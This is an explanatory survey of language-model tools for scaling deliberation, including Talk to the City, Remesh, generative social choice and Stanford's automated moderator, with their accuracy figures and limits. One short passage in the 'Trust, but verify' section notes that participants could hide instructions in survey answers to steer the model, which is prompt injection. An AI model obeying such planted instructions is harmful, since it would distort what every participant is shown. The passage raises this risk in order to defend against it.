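# Language models as tools for scaling deliberation: Talk to the City, Remesh, generative social choice and AI facilitators

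## Turning thousands of comments into a report: Talk to the City and Remesh

Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons, and may change their minds, before they make a collective decision. An opinion poll, by contrast, records what people already think. Juries deliberate, and so do citizens' assemblies. To run an assembly, a government or charity selects residents by lot, has experts brief them and asks them for recommendations on a public question.

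Deliberation is hard with many people. A group of more than a dozen or so needs someone to share out the speaking time, and someone to take notes and turn them into a text that the speakers would recognise. A citizens' assembly of about 50 to 200 members therefore splits into small tables, each with its own facilitator, and every extra table costs money. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) report in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* that an assembly costs hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars and takes months to prepare. An open call for comments is cheaper and can include any number of people, but a city that receives thirty thousand comments rarely has the staff to read them properly, and the commenters never hear from one another.

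Language models (AI systems that are trained on text and can read, summarise and write it) could ease the problem at several points. They can sort and summarise what large numbers of people say. They can also pick or write a short list of statements to represent a whole population, and the more mathematical versions of this guarantee each group proportional representation. Finally, they can help run the discussion itself, for instance by asking questions or drafting points of agreement.

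### From a comment to a claim

Talk to the City is an open-source summarising tool from the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit research group that works between the United States and Britain. An organiser, such as a union or a ministry, collects replies to an open question and uploads them as a spreadsheet. The tool also accepts interview transcripts. *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?* (Turan and McKenzie, 2024), a paper from the institute's own team, describes the steps that follow.

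Suppose a city asks its residents what would get them to ride the bus, and one of the three thousand replies reads: "I'd take the 14 home if it ran past nine. My shift ends at ten and a taxi costs me an hour's pay. And the stop by the hospital is pitch dark."

A language model first reads all the replies together and writes a two-level list of topics and subtopics. Here it might produce "Timetables", with the subtopic "Evening service", and "Bus stops", with the subtopic "Lighting". Using this list, the model then goes through the replies one at a time and extracts claims, each a single point linked to a quotation from the participant's comment. The shift worker's reply yields two: "Buses should run later in the evening", linked to the sentence about the 14, and "Bus stops need better lighting", linked to the sentence about the hospital. Next the model compares the claims within each subtopic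 and merges those with the same content, keeping all the quotations. If forty other people asked for later buses, the merged claim has forty-one quotations. Finally the software sorts the topics by number of claims and builds a web page with charts, where a reader can open "Timetables", find the claim and click through to what the shift worker wrote.

The model may leave out the mention of the hour's pay because it has no instruction to keep it. That pay is the reason for the request and arguably the most useful detail in the comment.

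The 2023 version worked in a different order. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes how the model first extracted the claims without a list of topics. The software then turned each claim into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and standard clustering algorithms grouped nearby claims. Finally, a language model wrote a label for each group. In the later version, the model lists the topics first, then reads each claim and assigns it to one. This should make the topics more coherent, but a claim about something the model overlooked when it drew up the list won't fit naturally under any of them.

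Both versions group ideas, whereas Polis, an older platform, groups people with similar voting records. Its users vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's short statements, and the grouping does not use their wording. Devine and colleagues thought clusters of ideas were more useful for an open question about priorities, where people with opposing politics may well want the same things.

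### How accurate are the reports?

The AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024), a public description of what Talk to the City is for, assumes that organisers can survey a representative enough sample of their population, that they can frame the topic clearly enough to get useful replies, and that readers will treat a report as "accurate but not precise". The first assumption matters a good deal because the software cannot detect who did not reply. The *Process Card* also puts secure voting outside the tool's scope, and warns that up to 10% of the opinions in reports so far either duplicated another opinion in the same topic or were placed under the wrong topic, which made some reports misleading.

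Organisers also influence the result, because they can edit the prompts to change the number of topics, the themes the model looks for, the length of the quotations and how readily the model merges similar claims. A report on a hundred paragraph-long replies usually cost less than ten dollars in 2024, so an organiser could run several and publish the one that reads best. The published quotations offer some protection against this, provided someone checks them.

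The most reliable measurement of errors comes from a small project in Michigan. In the summer of 2023, Silent Cry, a charity for formerly incarcerated people and their families, worked with the institute on video interviews with twelve people, about eight hours in all. Turan and McKenzie had the participants check the claims that GPT-4 extracted from the interviews. They flagged 26 of the 529 claims, or 4.9%. Seven were inaccurate, four were under the wrong topic, and the other fifteen were duplicates or claims that participants wanted removed for other reasons. Six of the twelve people flagged nothing, while one flagged five of 37 claims.

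That is a good result, and a very good one for outright misstatements (seven in 529). But the participants were checking what the model had written, so they had nothing to flag when it left something out. One interviewee came out of prison, could not find housing, and moved into an abandoned house because she felt safest there. She repaired it over the years until the owner signed it over to her. Turan and McKenzie say that no version of the report included her story among the quotations on housing. The model instead produced something closer to "there needs to be better access to housing", which is true but could have been written without an interview.

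The 4.9% also can't safely be applied to a consultation of thousands, where no one person can keep all the material in mind. None of the published accounts of the larger projects includes a comparable figure. The developers built a button for readers to report a claim as inaccurate, misfiled or out of place, but according to the *tttc-turbo documentation* only the option for out-of-place claims worked.

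### Where governments and others have used it

In 2023 the think tank Chatham House, the Taiwanese civic-technology community vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute ran Recursive Public, a pilot funded by OpenAI that asked about a thousand people what the priorities for governing AI should be. Participants wrote and voted on statements in Polis. The team took the international group's 389 statements, dropped those with few votes or no clear majority, and ran the remaining 250 through Talk to the City. The resulting map had nine clusters, which an analyst named by hand. The analyst thought one of them was probably two clusters, because the algorithm had joined statements about democracy with statements about cybersecurity despite a wide gap between them on the map. Devine and colleagues add that other analysts might legitimately have interpreted the clusters differently.

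The team could tell OpenAI that participants largely agreed about digital rights and the environmental impact of AI, and disagreed about geopolitics and international governance. OpenAI had no duty to act on these findings. vTaiwan's usual procedure ends with the Taiwanese parliament, and the pilot had no equivalent. The participants were also volunteers. In the international group, 52% lived in Britain, 52% worked in or around AI, and about 65% were men.

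Taiwan's digital ministry used the tool later that year for the AI Assembly, a series of five workshops at which more than 400 people gave over 2,000 opinions. The report had a heading for each workshop's set subject, such as medical data or education, but it also had headings that cut across subjects, such as "Society and Culture". Turan and McKenzie suspect that a human rapporteur would have kept to the official agenda. The institute and the ministry later interviewed users, who found that the report conveyed context better than earlier tools did. The report was also long, with some topics divided into ten subtopics, the maximum. In one draft, the model merged the question of whether technology would mean fewer hospital visits by patients with the question of whether it would mean fewer people keeping those patients company.

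*Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, is the transcript of a working meeting that included Audrey Tang, the Taiwanese politician behind much of this work, and Deger Turan of the institute. Tang told Turan that the tool needed to be as easy to set up as a Google form. She also wanted it to find cruxes, the points a disagreement depends on, and said that without them such a system is "just a glorified focus group". Turan demonstrated an experimental feature that let a user chat with a model standing in for a cluster of opinions. He said it would "probably not" represent the community accurately and recommended it only as a research aid.

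Talk to the City has had its largest audience in Japan, under the name "broad listening". The engineer Takahiro Anno used it in his 2024 campaign for governor of Tokyo. He lost, but that October he led a project for the broadcaster Nippon TV that applied the tool to more than 38,000 social media posts about the general election (Nishio, 2024, *A Review of the House of Representatives Election Analysis in Broad Listening*). Yuriko Koike, who won the governor's race, then brought him in to advise on the city's long-term strategy.

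Tokyo collected 27,915 opinions for that strategy and used AI to group, summarise and map them. Nishio (2025), in *Shin Tokyo 2050 Broad Listening*, names Talk to the City as one of the methods. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *ブロードリスニングによって集まった意見について* (on the opinions gathered through broad listening) reports that officials in response split four policy fields into narrower ones, for example separating tourism from "culture and entertainment", and added a new field for young people. This change to the headings of a plan is the most concrete effect on record for any use of the tool, though the city said it would also use the new structure to strengthen policy. The city counted everyone who sent an opinion as a "resident", wherever they lived.

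Japanese developers have since built their own version, Kouchou AI, which Anno's Digital Democracy 2030 project released as open source in March 2025. *public information AI* (Nishio, 2025) explains that the program draws on Talk to the City but suits the way local governments work, and that a planned feature would defend against groups that flood a consultation with the same opinion. Anno won a seat in the upper house of parliament that July. He told Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, that the people who use such tools may not be typical and that the AI may slant what they said. He therefore uses the tools to find views he had not come across, not to measure how many people hold them. That seems the right way to read any Talk to the City report.

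The original tool has since become a hosted web service. The project's code page, AI Objectives Institute's *Talk to the City*, offered it in that form in September 2025, with the code still open and a nested tree of topics replacing the map of claims. An organiser in 2026 can therefore choose from at least two free descendants of the 2023 program, but neither has a published error rate for a large consultation.

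### Remesh: letting participants rate one another

Talk to the City processes comments after people have written them. Its developers list the lack of back-and-forth between participants as an intentional limit, and without that exchange there is little deliberation in the strict sense. Remesh, a commercial platform that predates current language models, includes some exchange between participants.

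Remesh runs collective dialogues. A moderator sends many people background material and then an open question, and everyone types a reply. Each participant then sees a handful of other people's replies and says whether they agree with them and which of two replies is better. In a live session, this round takes a few minutes. Participants then learn how much of the group agreed with them and see a representative selection of answers, and the moderator can follow up on anything unexpected. Organisers can also let people take part in their own time, which is easier to arrange, but then participants don't see the group's results and the moderator has little room to improvise.

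Participants can't rate every answer, since 250 people rating each other's answers to a single question would have to cast about 62,000 votes. Remesh therefore estimates the missing votes, much as a film service predicts ratings for films a customer has not seen. Its main method combines a language model, which uses the content of the answers, with a latent factor model, which uses the votes already cast. The latent factor model learns a few numbers for each participant and each answer, and predicts agreement where the two sets of numbers match. The software then combines the actual and predicted votes to estimate what share of any group, such as women, Republicans or people over 60, agrees with any answer.

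An organiser could now take the answers with the most support overall. Konya and colleagues prefer bridging-based ranking, which ranks statements by how well they are supported across differing groups. Write *a*ᵢⱼ for the share of group *j* that agrees with answer *i*. With *N* groups, the bridging score of the answer is

*b*ᵢ = min(*a*ᵢ₁, *a*ᵢ₂, …, *a*ᵢN)

or in words, its support in the group that likes it least. Take two invented answers to the question of how an AI assistant should talk about vaccines, and three groups of equal size. "Urge everyone to get vaccinated" has the support of 92% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 40% of Republicans. "Give reputable sources and suggest asking a doctor" has 70%, 66% and 62%. The first answer wins on total support, by 70% to 66%. The second wins on bridging, by 62 to 40.

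The rule gives every listed group something close to a veto, so whoever draws up the list has a lot of influence over the result. Konya and colleagues used age, gender, religion, race, education and political party. A minority that cuts across those categories, such as night-shift workers, has no such protection. The minimum is also sensitive to error, because if the software underestimates just one group's support, that can push an answer far down the ranking. When the public disagrees on a question, the top-ranked answer may be one that avoids the question. Konya and colleagues concede that their process does not directly handle cases where there is no consensus and someone must still decide.

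### Three policies in two weeks each

In 2023, Konya, who works at Remesh, and his colleagues used these methods to write rules for AI assistants, funded by an OpenAI grant programme. This was an early attempt to have a language model draft policy from public opinion, and it used GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

They began with a live dialogue among 250 to 300 Americans and took the answers with the highest bridging scores. One GPT-4 prompt summarised the ideas in those answers. A second used the summary, the answers and two examples of good clauses to write policy clauses. The software then looked for the answer that best justified each clause and had GPT-4 rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the clause followed from that answer. The clause's justification score was this rating multiplied by the answer's bridging score. For example, a clause requiring the assistant to link to reputable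 medical sources followed strongly (0.8) from an answer with a bridging score of 0.6, so its justification score was 0.48.

This produced 30 to 40 clauses, from which the organisers picked 7 to 15 by hand. Experts then revised the draft. Doctors objected that "trusted sources" was undefined, and the organisers added a ranking of sources, with medical society guidelines at the top and a single doctor's opinion at the bottom. The public raised objections in a second dialogue, and 1,000 people voted on the final text in a third.

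| Subject | Participants | Cost of recruiting them | Support overall | Support in least supportive group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | $12,000 | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | $9,651 | 81% | 75% |
| Vaccines | 1,600 | $9,544 | 78% | 72% |

Each trial took about two weeks. The team chose vaccines as one subject to see whether the method would fail on a partisan issue, and at least 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans alike backed the result.

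There are reasons to discount the figures somewhat. The costs cover only recruitment and leave out the organisers' time, which makes the comparison with a citizens' assembly too flattering. The clauses are mostly mild ("Do not produce misinformation"), and a team selected the text for broad appeal, so high support is to be expected. Measuring how much the public dialogues added would require the same vote on a policy written by a few experts or by GPT-4 alone. As evidence that people changed their minds, Konya and colleagues report that support for a policy rose after participants had gone through it clause by clause. Deliberation could explain the rise, but it could equally be that people warm to a document once they have agreed with most of its parts.

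The human organisers also kept a lot of control. They wrote the educational material and the questions, found the experts through their own contacts, and chose the clauses and the edits. Konya and colleagues list this as one weakness of the process and propose standard procedures and more transparency to address it.

### Global Dialogues

The main successor to these trials is *Global Dialogues*, a standing programme run by the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that ran public consultations with OpenAI, Anthropic and others in 2023 and 2024. The programme uses Remesh for the discussion and the survey firm Prolific to recruit people around the world. Sessions last 15 to 60 minutes. Some questions recur in every round to track how attitudes to AI change, and outside organisations can add their own. The results go into an open dataset.

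A Global Dialogue gathers views and leaves others to draw conclusions from them, whereas Konya's team wanted a finished policy and went back to the public twice to get it. The shortest sessions, at 15 minutes, also leave participants very little time to learn about an issue, read other people's answers and reconsider their own, so they are probably closer to a good survey than to an assembly. Recursive Public had the problem that no one was obliged to listen to its results. To address this, the Collective Intelligence Project invites companies and governments to sign up as a "committed audience" and promise in advance to take the results of the dialogues into account.

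## Choosing statements that represent everyone in proportion: generative social choice

Remesh's bridging score protects only the groups on the organiser's list, and it rewards answers that nobody strongly objects to. A minister who will read only five statements may instead want them to reflect the range of opinion, with larger groups getting more of the space. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into a collective decision, has rules for choosing such a set. They work much like proportional elections to a committee, with statements in place of candidates. But these rules need a list of statements to choose from, and the best statement for a group may be one that nobody has written yet.

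In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) proposed using a language model to write the missing candidate statements. Theorists can prove properties of voting rules, but nobody can prove much about a language model. They therefore assume that the model answers certain queries perfectly, and prove that a procedure built on those answers is fair. Then they measure how well a real model answers the queries. The proofs still hold when a better model comes along, but the measurements have to be repeated.

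### Two queries and a definition of fairness

Each person *i* would give each possible statement *α* some rating *u*ᵢ(*α*), although nobody has asked for most of these ratings. A discriminative query predicts one of them:

DISC(*i*, *α*) = *u*ᵢ(*α*)

A generative query requests a new statement. It takes a group *S* and a number *r*, and returns the statement whose *r*-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible:

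GEN(*S*, *r*) = arg max over *α* of the *r*-th highest value in {*u*ᵢ(*α*) : *i* ∈ *S*}

If *r* = 1, the statement can suit one member perfectly, regardless of how the others rate it. If *r* equals the size of the group, it has to suit even the least satisfied member. For values in between, some *r* members must all rate the statement highly, but it doesn't matter which ones.

A slate is a short list of statements chosen to represent a whole population's views. If *n* people share *k* places on it, each place stands for *n*/*k* people. Fish and colleagues' fairness condition is balanced justified representation, or BJR. To meet it, there must be a way to assign every person *i* to a statement *ω*(*i*) on the slate, with equal numbers per statement (give or take one person), such that no group *S*, statement *α* and rating *θ* satisfy all of the following:

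- |*S*| ≥ *n*/*k*
- *u*ᵢ(*α*) ≥ *θ* for everyone in *S*
- *u*ᵢ(*ω*(*i*)) < *θ* for everyone in *S*

In words, the slate may not ignore a group that is large and united enough to deserve a statement.

Suppose a slate has three places, and two-thirds of the population hold one view while the rest hold another. Without the requirement to assign equal numbers of people to each statement, a slate with one statement for the larger camp and two for the smaller would pass, because everyone would have a statement they like. Even with this requirement, BJR is fairly weak. It is satisfied if just one member of the group is assigned a statement at level *θ*, and it doesn't guarantee a statement to a minority smaller than *n*/*k*.

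### How Process 1 fills the slate

The main procedure, which Fish and colleagues call Process 1, fills one place at a time. Suppose a town asks six residents about traffic on the high street and has room for two statements, so that each place stands for three people. To keep the example small, only three statements are possible: A would close the street to cars, B would close it on Sundays, and C would keep it open and add parking. On a scale from 0 to 6, the residents would rate them like this:

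| Resident | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Each place on the slate represents three people, so the process compares the statements' third-highest ratings. These are 6 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C, so A fills the first place. The process then removes the three residents who rate A highest. Among residents 4, 5 and 6, who remain, the third-highest ratings are 0 for A, 2 for B and 5 for C, so C fills the second place. A slate of A and B would have violated BJR, because these three residents all rate C at 5 or more and neither A nor B above 4.

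A search for the one consensus statement with the highest minimum rating would pick B, which also has the highest total. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, is designed to find a single group statement, whereas generative social choice keeps each camp's preferred statement.

Given perfect answers, Process 1 always satisfies BJR. To prove this, suppose that a group of at least *n*/*k* people all rate some statement at *θ* or above. At the start of the first round in which any of them drops out, the whole group is still present, so the process could choose their statement. It chooses another only if the other statement's *n*/*k*-th highest rating is at least as high as that of the group's statement. The people who drop out are those who rate the chosen statement highest, so any group member who leaves in that round rates it at *θ* or above, and the group has no complaint under BJR.

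### When the opinions do not fit in the prompt

In the first round, the generative query covers the whole population, so the model has to process everyone's opinions at once. In 2023, the full survey answers of 100 people exceeded GPT-4's input limit, so Fish and colleagues had a model condense them first. Newer models accept far more text, but a large enough consultation will still exceed their limits.

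Working in small batches doesn't solve the problem. There may be one statement that everybody likes and, for every possible batch of people, another that only that batch likes. A model that is shown one batch at a time can then correctly return the narrow statement every time and never produce the popular one. Fish and colleagues use this construction to prove that no number of queries can guarantee BJR if the model can read the opinions of only somewhat fewer than *n*/*k* people at once. Even when it can read an eighth of the population at once, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the population.

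Real opinions are unlikely to be so perverse, because there would have to be statements that appeal to both ends of the political spectrum and to nobody in the middle, and likewise for every other odd combination. The standard measure of this complexity is the VC dimension, *d*, which here is the size of the largest set of people for whom every possible subset has some statement that its members, and no one else in the set, would approve of. If people differ along three axes, such as social, fiscal and religious views, and each statement appeals to a certain range on each axis, then *d* is 6.

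When *d* is finite, random sampling restores the guarantee. In each round, the process draws a fresh random sample and queries the model only about the people in it who have not yet dropped out. Each sample needs on the order of *k*⁴(*d* + log(*k*/*δ*)) people, where *δ* is the chance of failure the organiser accepts. This number does not depend on the size of the population, so a sample large enough for a big city is also large enough for a country.

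This result shows what is possible, but it isn't suited to planning a survey. The proof multiplies the formula by 16 and by an unspecified constant. For five places, a *d* of 6 and a 1% chance of failure, that comes to about 120,000 people times the constant. Organisers with a smaller sample have to trust that it is good enough, as pollsters do, because the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it.

### The abortion pilot

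The first version of the work studied opinions on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Participants mostly agreed, and four of the five resulting statements were about privacy and control over personal data. For the March 2025 revision, Fish and colleagues chose abortion, which is a harder test.

In August 2024, the researchers surveyed 100 Americans who matched the population on gender and 2020 presidential vote. Each participant answered four background questions, summarized their position in three sentences, and rated how well five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The researchers discarded a few submissions that appeared to be machine-written, including one that contained a notice that the user had reached the free GPT-4o limit.

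The model's predictions of these ratings had an error of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale, roughly the difference between "very well" and "excellently". A model's accuracy depends on how much information it has about each person. In the team's earlier tests on a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, GPT-4 predicted 57% of votes correctly from one comment and two votes per person, and 72% from three comments and twenty votes, compared with 50% for guessing.

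Generative queries were harder. When GPT-4 wrote one statement for a large group, the result tended to be bland and hardly changed with *r*. The team therefore also had the model write statements for smaller clusters of like-minded people, and used discriminative queries to pick the best candidate. This helps, but it relies on model outputs to evaluate other model outputs, and nobody knows how far the chosen statement falls short of the best possible one.

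Three of the five statements on the abortion slate express nearly the same view, that abortion should be legal and the decision belongs to the woman. Another says it should be illegal in most cases. The last rejects abortion as birth control but would allow it after rape or incest or when the mother's life is in danger. The repetition is roughly what proportionality requires, since about 60 of the 100 participants liked one of the two pro-choice examples best. About eight preferred a cut-off after the first trimester, too few to get a statement, because each statement represented twenty people. Five different statements would be more useful to a reader who wants to know what positions exist rather than how common they are.

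A fresh sample of 100 people then rated the slate. 84 felt it represented them "excellently" or "exceptionally", and the mean rating was 5.31 out of 6. For comparison, the team gave GPT-4o all the survey responses in a single prompt and had it write five statements. For that slate, the corresponding figures were 78 of 100 and a mean of 5.15.

A single prompt did almost as well as the full method, and a gap of six people in a hundred could be due to chance. The prompt was also a fairly weak baseline. It specified five different beliefs, each with as much support as possible, but did not mention proportions, so a better prompt might have closed the gap. Both sets of scores are somewhat inflated, because the team matched validators to statements after the validators had rated them, choosing the match with the highest total rating that put twenty people with each statement.

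### Word budgets and imperfect answers

The main reason to use Process 1 rather than a single prompt is therefore its guarantee, which assumes perfect answers. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) worked out how much of the guarantee holds when the answers are imperfect.

The procedure also uses a word budget in place of the fixed number of statements. If 80 people share 160 words, each controls two, so a group of twenty can pool theirs for a 40-word statement. A large group can thus have one detailed statement instead of three near-copies. The procedure starts at the highest rating level and searches for statements of various lengths that many people would rate at least that highly. When a statement's supporters have enough words between them to cover its length, it joins the slate and the people whose words were used drop out. When no statement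 has enough support, the procedure moves down to the next level.

Four numbers describe the errors. Predicted ratings may be wrong by up to *β* points. A generated statement may have only a fraction *γ* of the supporters that the best one would have, may fall short by *δ* rating points, and may be the best only among statements no longer than a fraction *μ* of the permitted length. Boehmer and colleagues prove that, even with these errors, no group at least 1/(*γμ*) times the normal qualifying size can have a valid complaint in which every member's shortfall exceeds 2*β* + *δ* points. The prediction error counts twice because the model can both underrate the statement a group wanted and overrate the one it got.

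If *β* and *δ* are one point each, and *γ* and *μ* are 0.8, the guarantee covers only groups more than one and a half times the normal size, and only when every member is more than three points (2*β* + *δ*) worse off than they could have been. That is not much protection on a six-point scale. *β* is the largest error on any prediction, so a model whose average error is 0.93 will have a *β* well above one. Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no other procedure can improve on the 2*β* + *δ* term. In their simulations, which used random errors, the slates were much fairer than this worst case.

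Their working version, PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), uses GPT-4o and needs only some text from each person. They compared it with four alternatives on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments from 41 people in Bowling Green. The table gives the mean score, on a scale from 1 to 6, for how well people's assigned statements fit their views.

| Method | Birth control, balanced | Birth control, imbalanced | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
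|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 | 3.87 | 3.39 | 3.54 |
| PROSE with five statements of any length | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 2.76 |
| Clustering, then one statement per cluster | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| One prompt with all the texts | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| One prompt with only the topic | 2.58 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.54 |

PROSE came first every time, and 14 of the 16 differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. Unlike in the abortion pilot, the single prompts called for proportional statements, so these results are better evidence for the method. Oddly, GPT-4o did better on the obesity drug when it had not seen the reviews.

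However, all the scores came from a separate GPT-4o prompt rather than from the reviewers or residents, and model judges often agree only weakly with the people they stand in for. Boehmer and colleagues designed this prompt to differ from the one inside PROSE, so that PROSE would not be evaluated with its own prompt, and found a relatively low correlation between the two. This makes the test more independent, but it also means that at least one of the prompts must be estimating preferences poorly, since both are supposed to estimate the same ones.

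The team also tested 100 alternative statements against each slate to check for violations of the fairness condition. Between 5% and 19% of the alternatives revealed a violation in PROSE's slates, compared with 13% to 65% for slates from the single prompt with all the texts. However, the alternatives came from PROSE's own run, so they had already been available for its slate. Each PROSE run took 31 to 65 minutes and used 9.6 to 25.4 million input tokens (word fragments) for at most 80 short texts. That is much more computation than Talk to the City uses, since it processes each comment a few times.

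### "Trust, but verify"

Both teams worry about manipulation and bias. A participant could steer what the model writes for everyone by hiding instructions in a survey answer, which is known as prompt injection. The model may also predict some people's ratings less accurately than others', or write more statements from viewpoints it tends to favour. Boehmer and colleagues say their method should at most inform political decisions, not automate them.

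For high-stakes uses, Fish and colleagues propose to "trust, but verify". The organisers return the slate to the voters, who rate it themselves and can propose alternatives. The organisers adopt it only if these real ratings reveal no group with a justified complaint. If a model had given the town A and B, for example, residents 4 to 6 could have proposed C and shown that all three preferred it. If a slate fails, the organisers can rerun the process or choose from the statements that people actually voted on.

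With this check, even a badly corrupted model can do no worse than a conventional vote on the same statements. It is also the only protection here that doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. However, it requires another round of participation, and voters have to think of the better statement themselves. The abortion pilot used a partial version of the check. New people rated the slate, but the original participants never saw it.

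### Extensions and criticism in 2026

Much of the follow-up work comes from the same group of researchers, so outside scrutiny is still limited. Ariel Procaccia of Harvard co-wrote both papers above and the two from 2026 below.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the generative query is very hard to carry out, because it requires finding the best of all possible statements. Their method only has to draw statements at random from a source such as a language model. It looks for a single statement and gives minorities a veto in proportion to their size. For instance, 30% of voters can block any statement if they all prefer the same 70% of the alternatives to it. In the high street example, residents 4 to 6 can block A and residents 1 to 3 can block C, which leaves B.

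Chooi and colleagues propose this as a fix for the Habermas Machine, whose voting rule can let a slight majority override everyone else. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins. Under the proportional veto, the minority can block it. But the size of a group's veto depends on which alternatives the model tends to write, so whoever chooses the model and the prompt influences the outcome. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters would need to find the model and prompt broadly acceptable. So far they have tested the method only on preferences that ChatGPT invented for imaginary people.

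Fish and colleagues instruct a model to please the least satisfied member of a group, but it may not succeed. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) offers another answer to this weakness. It treats each successive word fragment as a small collective decision and searches for the text that scores best on a chosen measure of fairness. This makes the writing process easier to check, but the result is again one statement for everybody.

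*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applies proportional representation to chatbots. If a user asks whether there should be compulsory national service, the chatbot would consult simulated members of the public before it answers. It might choose ten out of a thousand, using a rule related to BJR to ensure that the ten represent the thousand proportionally. Kraiczy and colleagues consider the earlier slate-writing methods too slow for this because they need many model calls. Their rule beat random selection and standard clustering on political opinions from Remesh and on personal advice from Reddit. They had no ratings from real people, so the experiments measured only how well the ten represented the other simulations.

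## Running the discussion: Stanford's automated moderator and AI facilitators

The tools described so far process text that people usually wrote alone. Spoken discussion still needs a facilitator for every small group, which adds cost and can introduce bias. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Better than Human?* (2025), Alice Siu of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab told a webinar that some moderators still add too many of their own opinions, even after a lot of training.

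Siu's lab and its partners have used an automated moderator since 2018. The software runs a discussion by fixed procedures and never comments on what anyone says. AI facilitators, which are language models that help run a discussion, are newer.

### A session on the Stanford platform

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform imitates Deliberative Polling, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin introduced in the 1990s. Organisers survey a representative sample of the public, hand out balanced briefing material, have participants discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. They do not ask the groups to agree. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026), Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong describe how their software does the moderator's job.

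Suppose a city holds such a poll about its buses. Participants open a web page, and the software randomly assigns them to video rooms of 8 to 15 people. After instructions and introductions, a recorded voice presents the first proposal, such as running buses until midnight, and the screen shows arguments for and against it that the organisers have vetted.

Everyone's microphone starts muted. A participant who clicks "Request to Speak" gets 45 seconds, and anyone else who clicks joins a queue that the whole room can see. An urgent interruption can last 15 seconds and stops the speaker's clock. The developers considered a weighted queue that was slightly more equitable, but people in early tests preferred one they could follow.

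If a participant has not spoken for about three minutes, a private message, which the developers call a nudge, encourages them to speak. Some nudges address the person by name, and others mention a listed argument that the group has barely discussed. If the whole room is silent for 20 seconds, everyone gets a nudge.

Any participant can call a vote on leaving a topic. It passes if more than half of those who respond agree, with at least two votes in favour. If the group overruns its time by 20%, the software moves on anyway. In the last 15 minutes, participants propose questions for the expert panel, rank them, improve the wording and choose two.

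### What follows fixed rules and what uses AI

The queue, timers and votes follow fixed rules. AI transcribes the speech, estimates how relevant and toxic each contribution is, and tracks which listed arguments have come up. Since 2025 it has also been able to condense the questions from all the rooms into a short list for the experts.

The software now has less power over offensive speakers than it used to. According to Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020), a high toxicity score in early 2020 triggered a poll of the other participants, and if most found the remark offensive, the software cut the speaker off for a few minutes. The poll still takes place, but the result now goes to a human supervisor, who decides what to do. In *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, Fishkin's team calls the platform "AI-assisted" rather than AI-facilitated because the group itself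 makes decisions such as whether it has discussed a proposal enough.

This restraint has drawbacks. Stanford instructs human moderators in its guidelines not to correct false statements, and the software doesn't correct them either, so corrections have to come from the other participants, the briefing material and the experts. The nudges also draw only on the organisers' list of arguments. If a night-shift worker raises a point the organisers didn't think of, no nudge will remind the group of it.

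### Comparisons with human moderators

The developers' first comparison, published in 2023, used a Japanese poll from April 2020 in which 157 people discussed solar power in Tokyo. According to Gelauff and colleagues, participants were about as satisfied as those at a face-to-face event on a comparable topic. But the two events had different participants, so the moderator was not the only difference between them.

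A Finnish experiment in November 2023 was much stronger. The organisers recruited 671 people from a random sample of 30,000 and randomly assigned them to meet with a human moderator, either face to face or on Zoom, or to use the Stanford platform. They discussed four citizens' initiatives on drug policy and fuel prices in groups of about ten. Herne and Grönlund, in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, report that participants in all three conditions learned and changed their opinions in the same direction, by only slightly different amounts. Support for legalising cannabis rose, for example. Lovio, in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, adds that almost all participants thought the event was a success, and quotes one of the researchers as saying the automated version was considerably cheaper.

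This is good evidence that a queue and a timer are enough for a Deliberative Poll. However, participants in all three conditions had the same briefing material and could question experts, which may explain much of what they learned. Surveys of opinion and knowledge also can't show whether the conversations were equally good. A 2025 trial in Nepal, with 268 people and no video, mostly reproduced the Finnish result under harder technical conditions.

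Fishkin's team tested the whole procedure on a larger scale in 2021, when 962 Americans discussed climate and energy in 104 groups, while a control group of 661 only answered the surveys. The participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. By the end, a majority of Republicans supported "serious action to reduce greenhouse gases", and Democrats had become more favourable to new nuclear plants. Participants rated the platform at least as highly as people in other projects had rated human moderators. Since the control group had no briefing, experts or discussion, the opinion changes reflect the whole event and are weak evidence of the moderator's own effect.

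### Do nudges work?

Testing whether nudges improve a discussion requires judging thousands of contributions. Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 for this in *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*. The model read each contribution along with what came before and rated it from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether it gave examples, introduced new ideas, built on earlier statements, and was likely to improve the discussion that followed.

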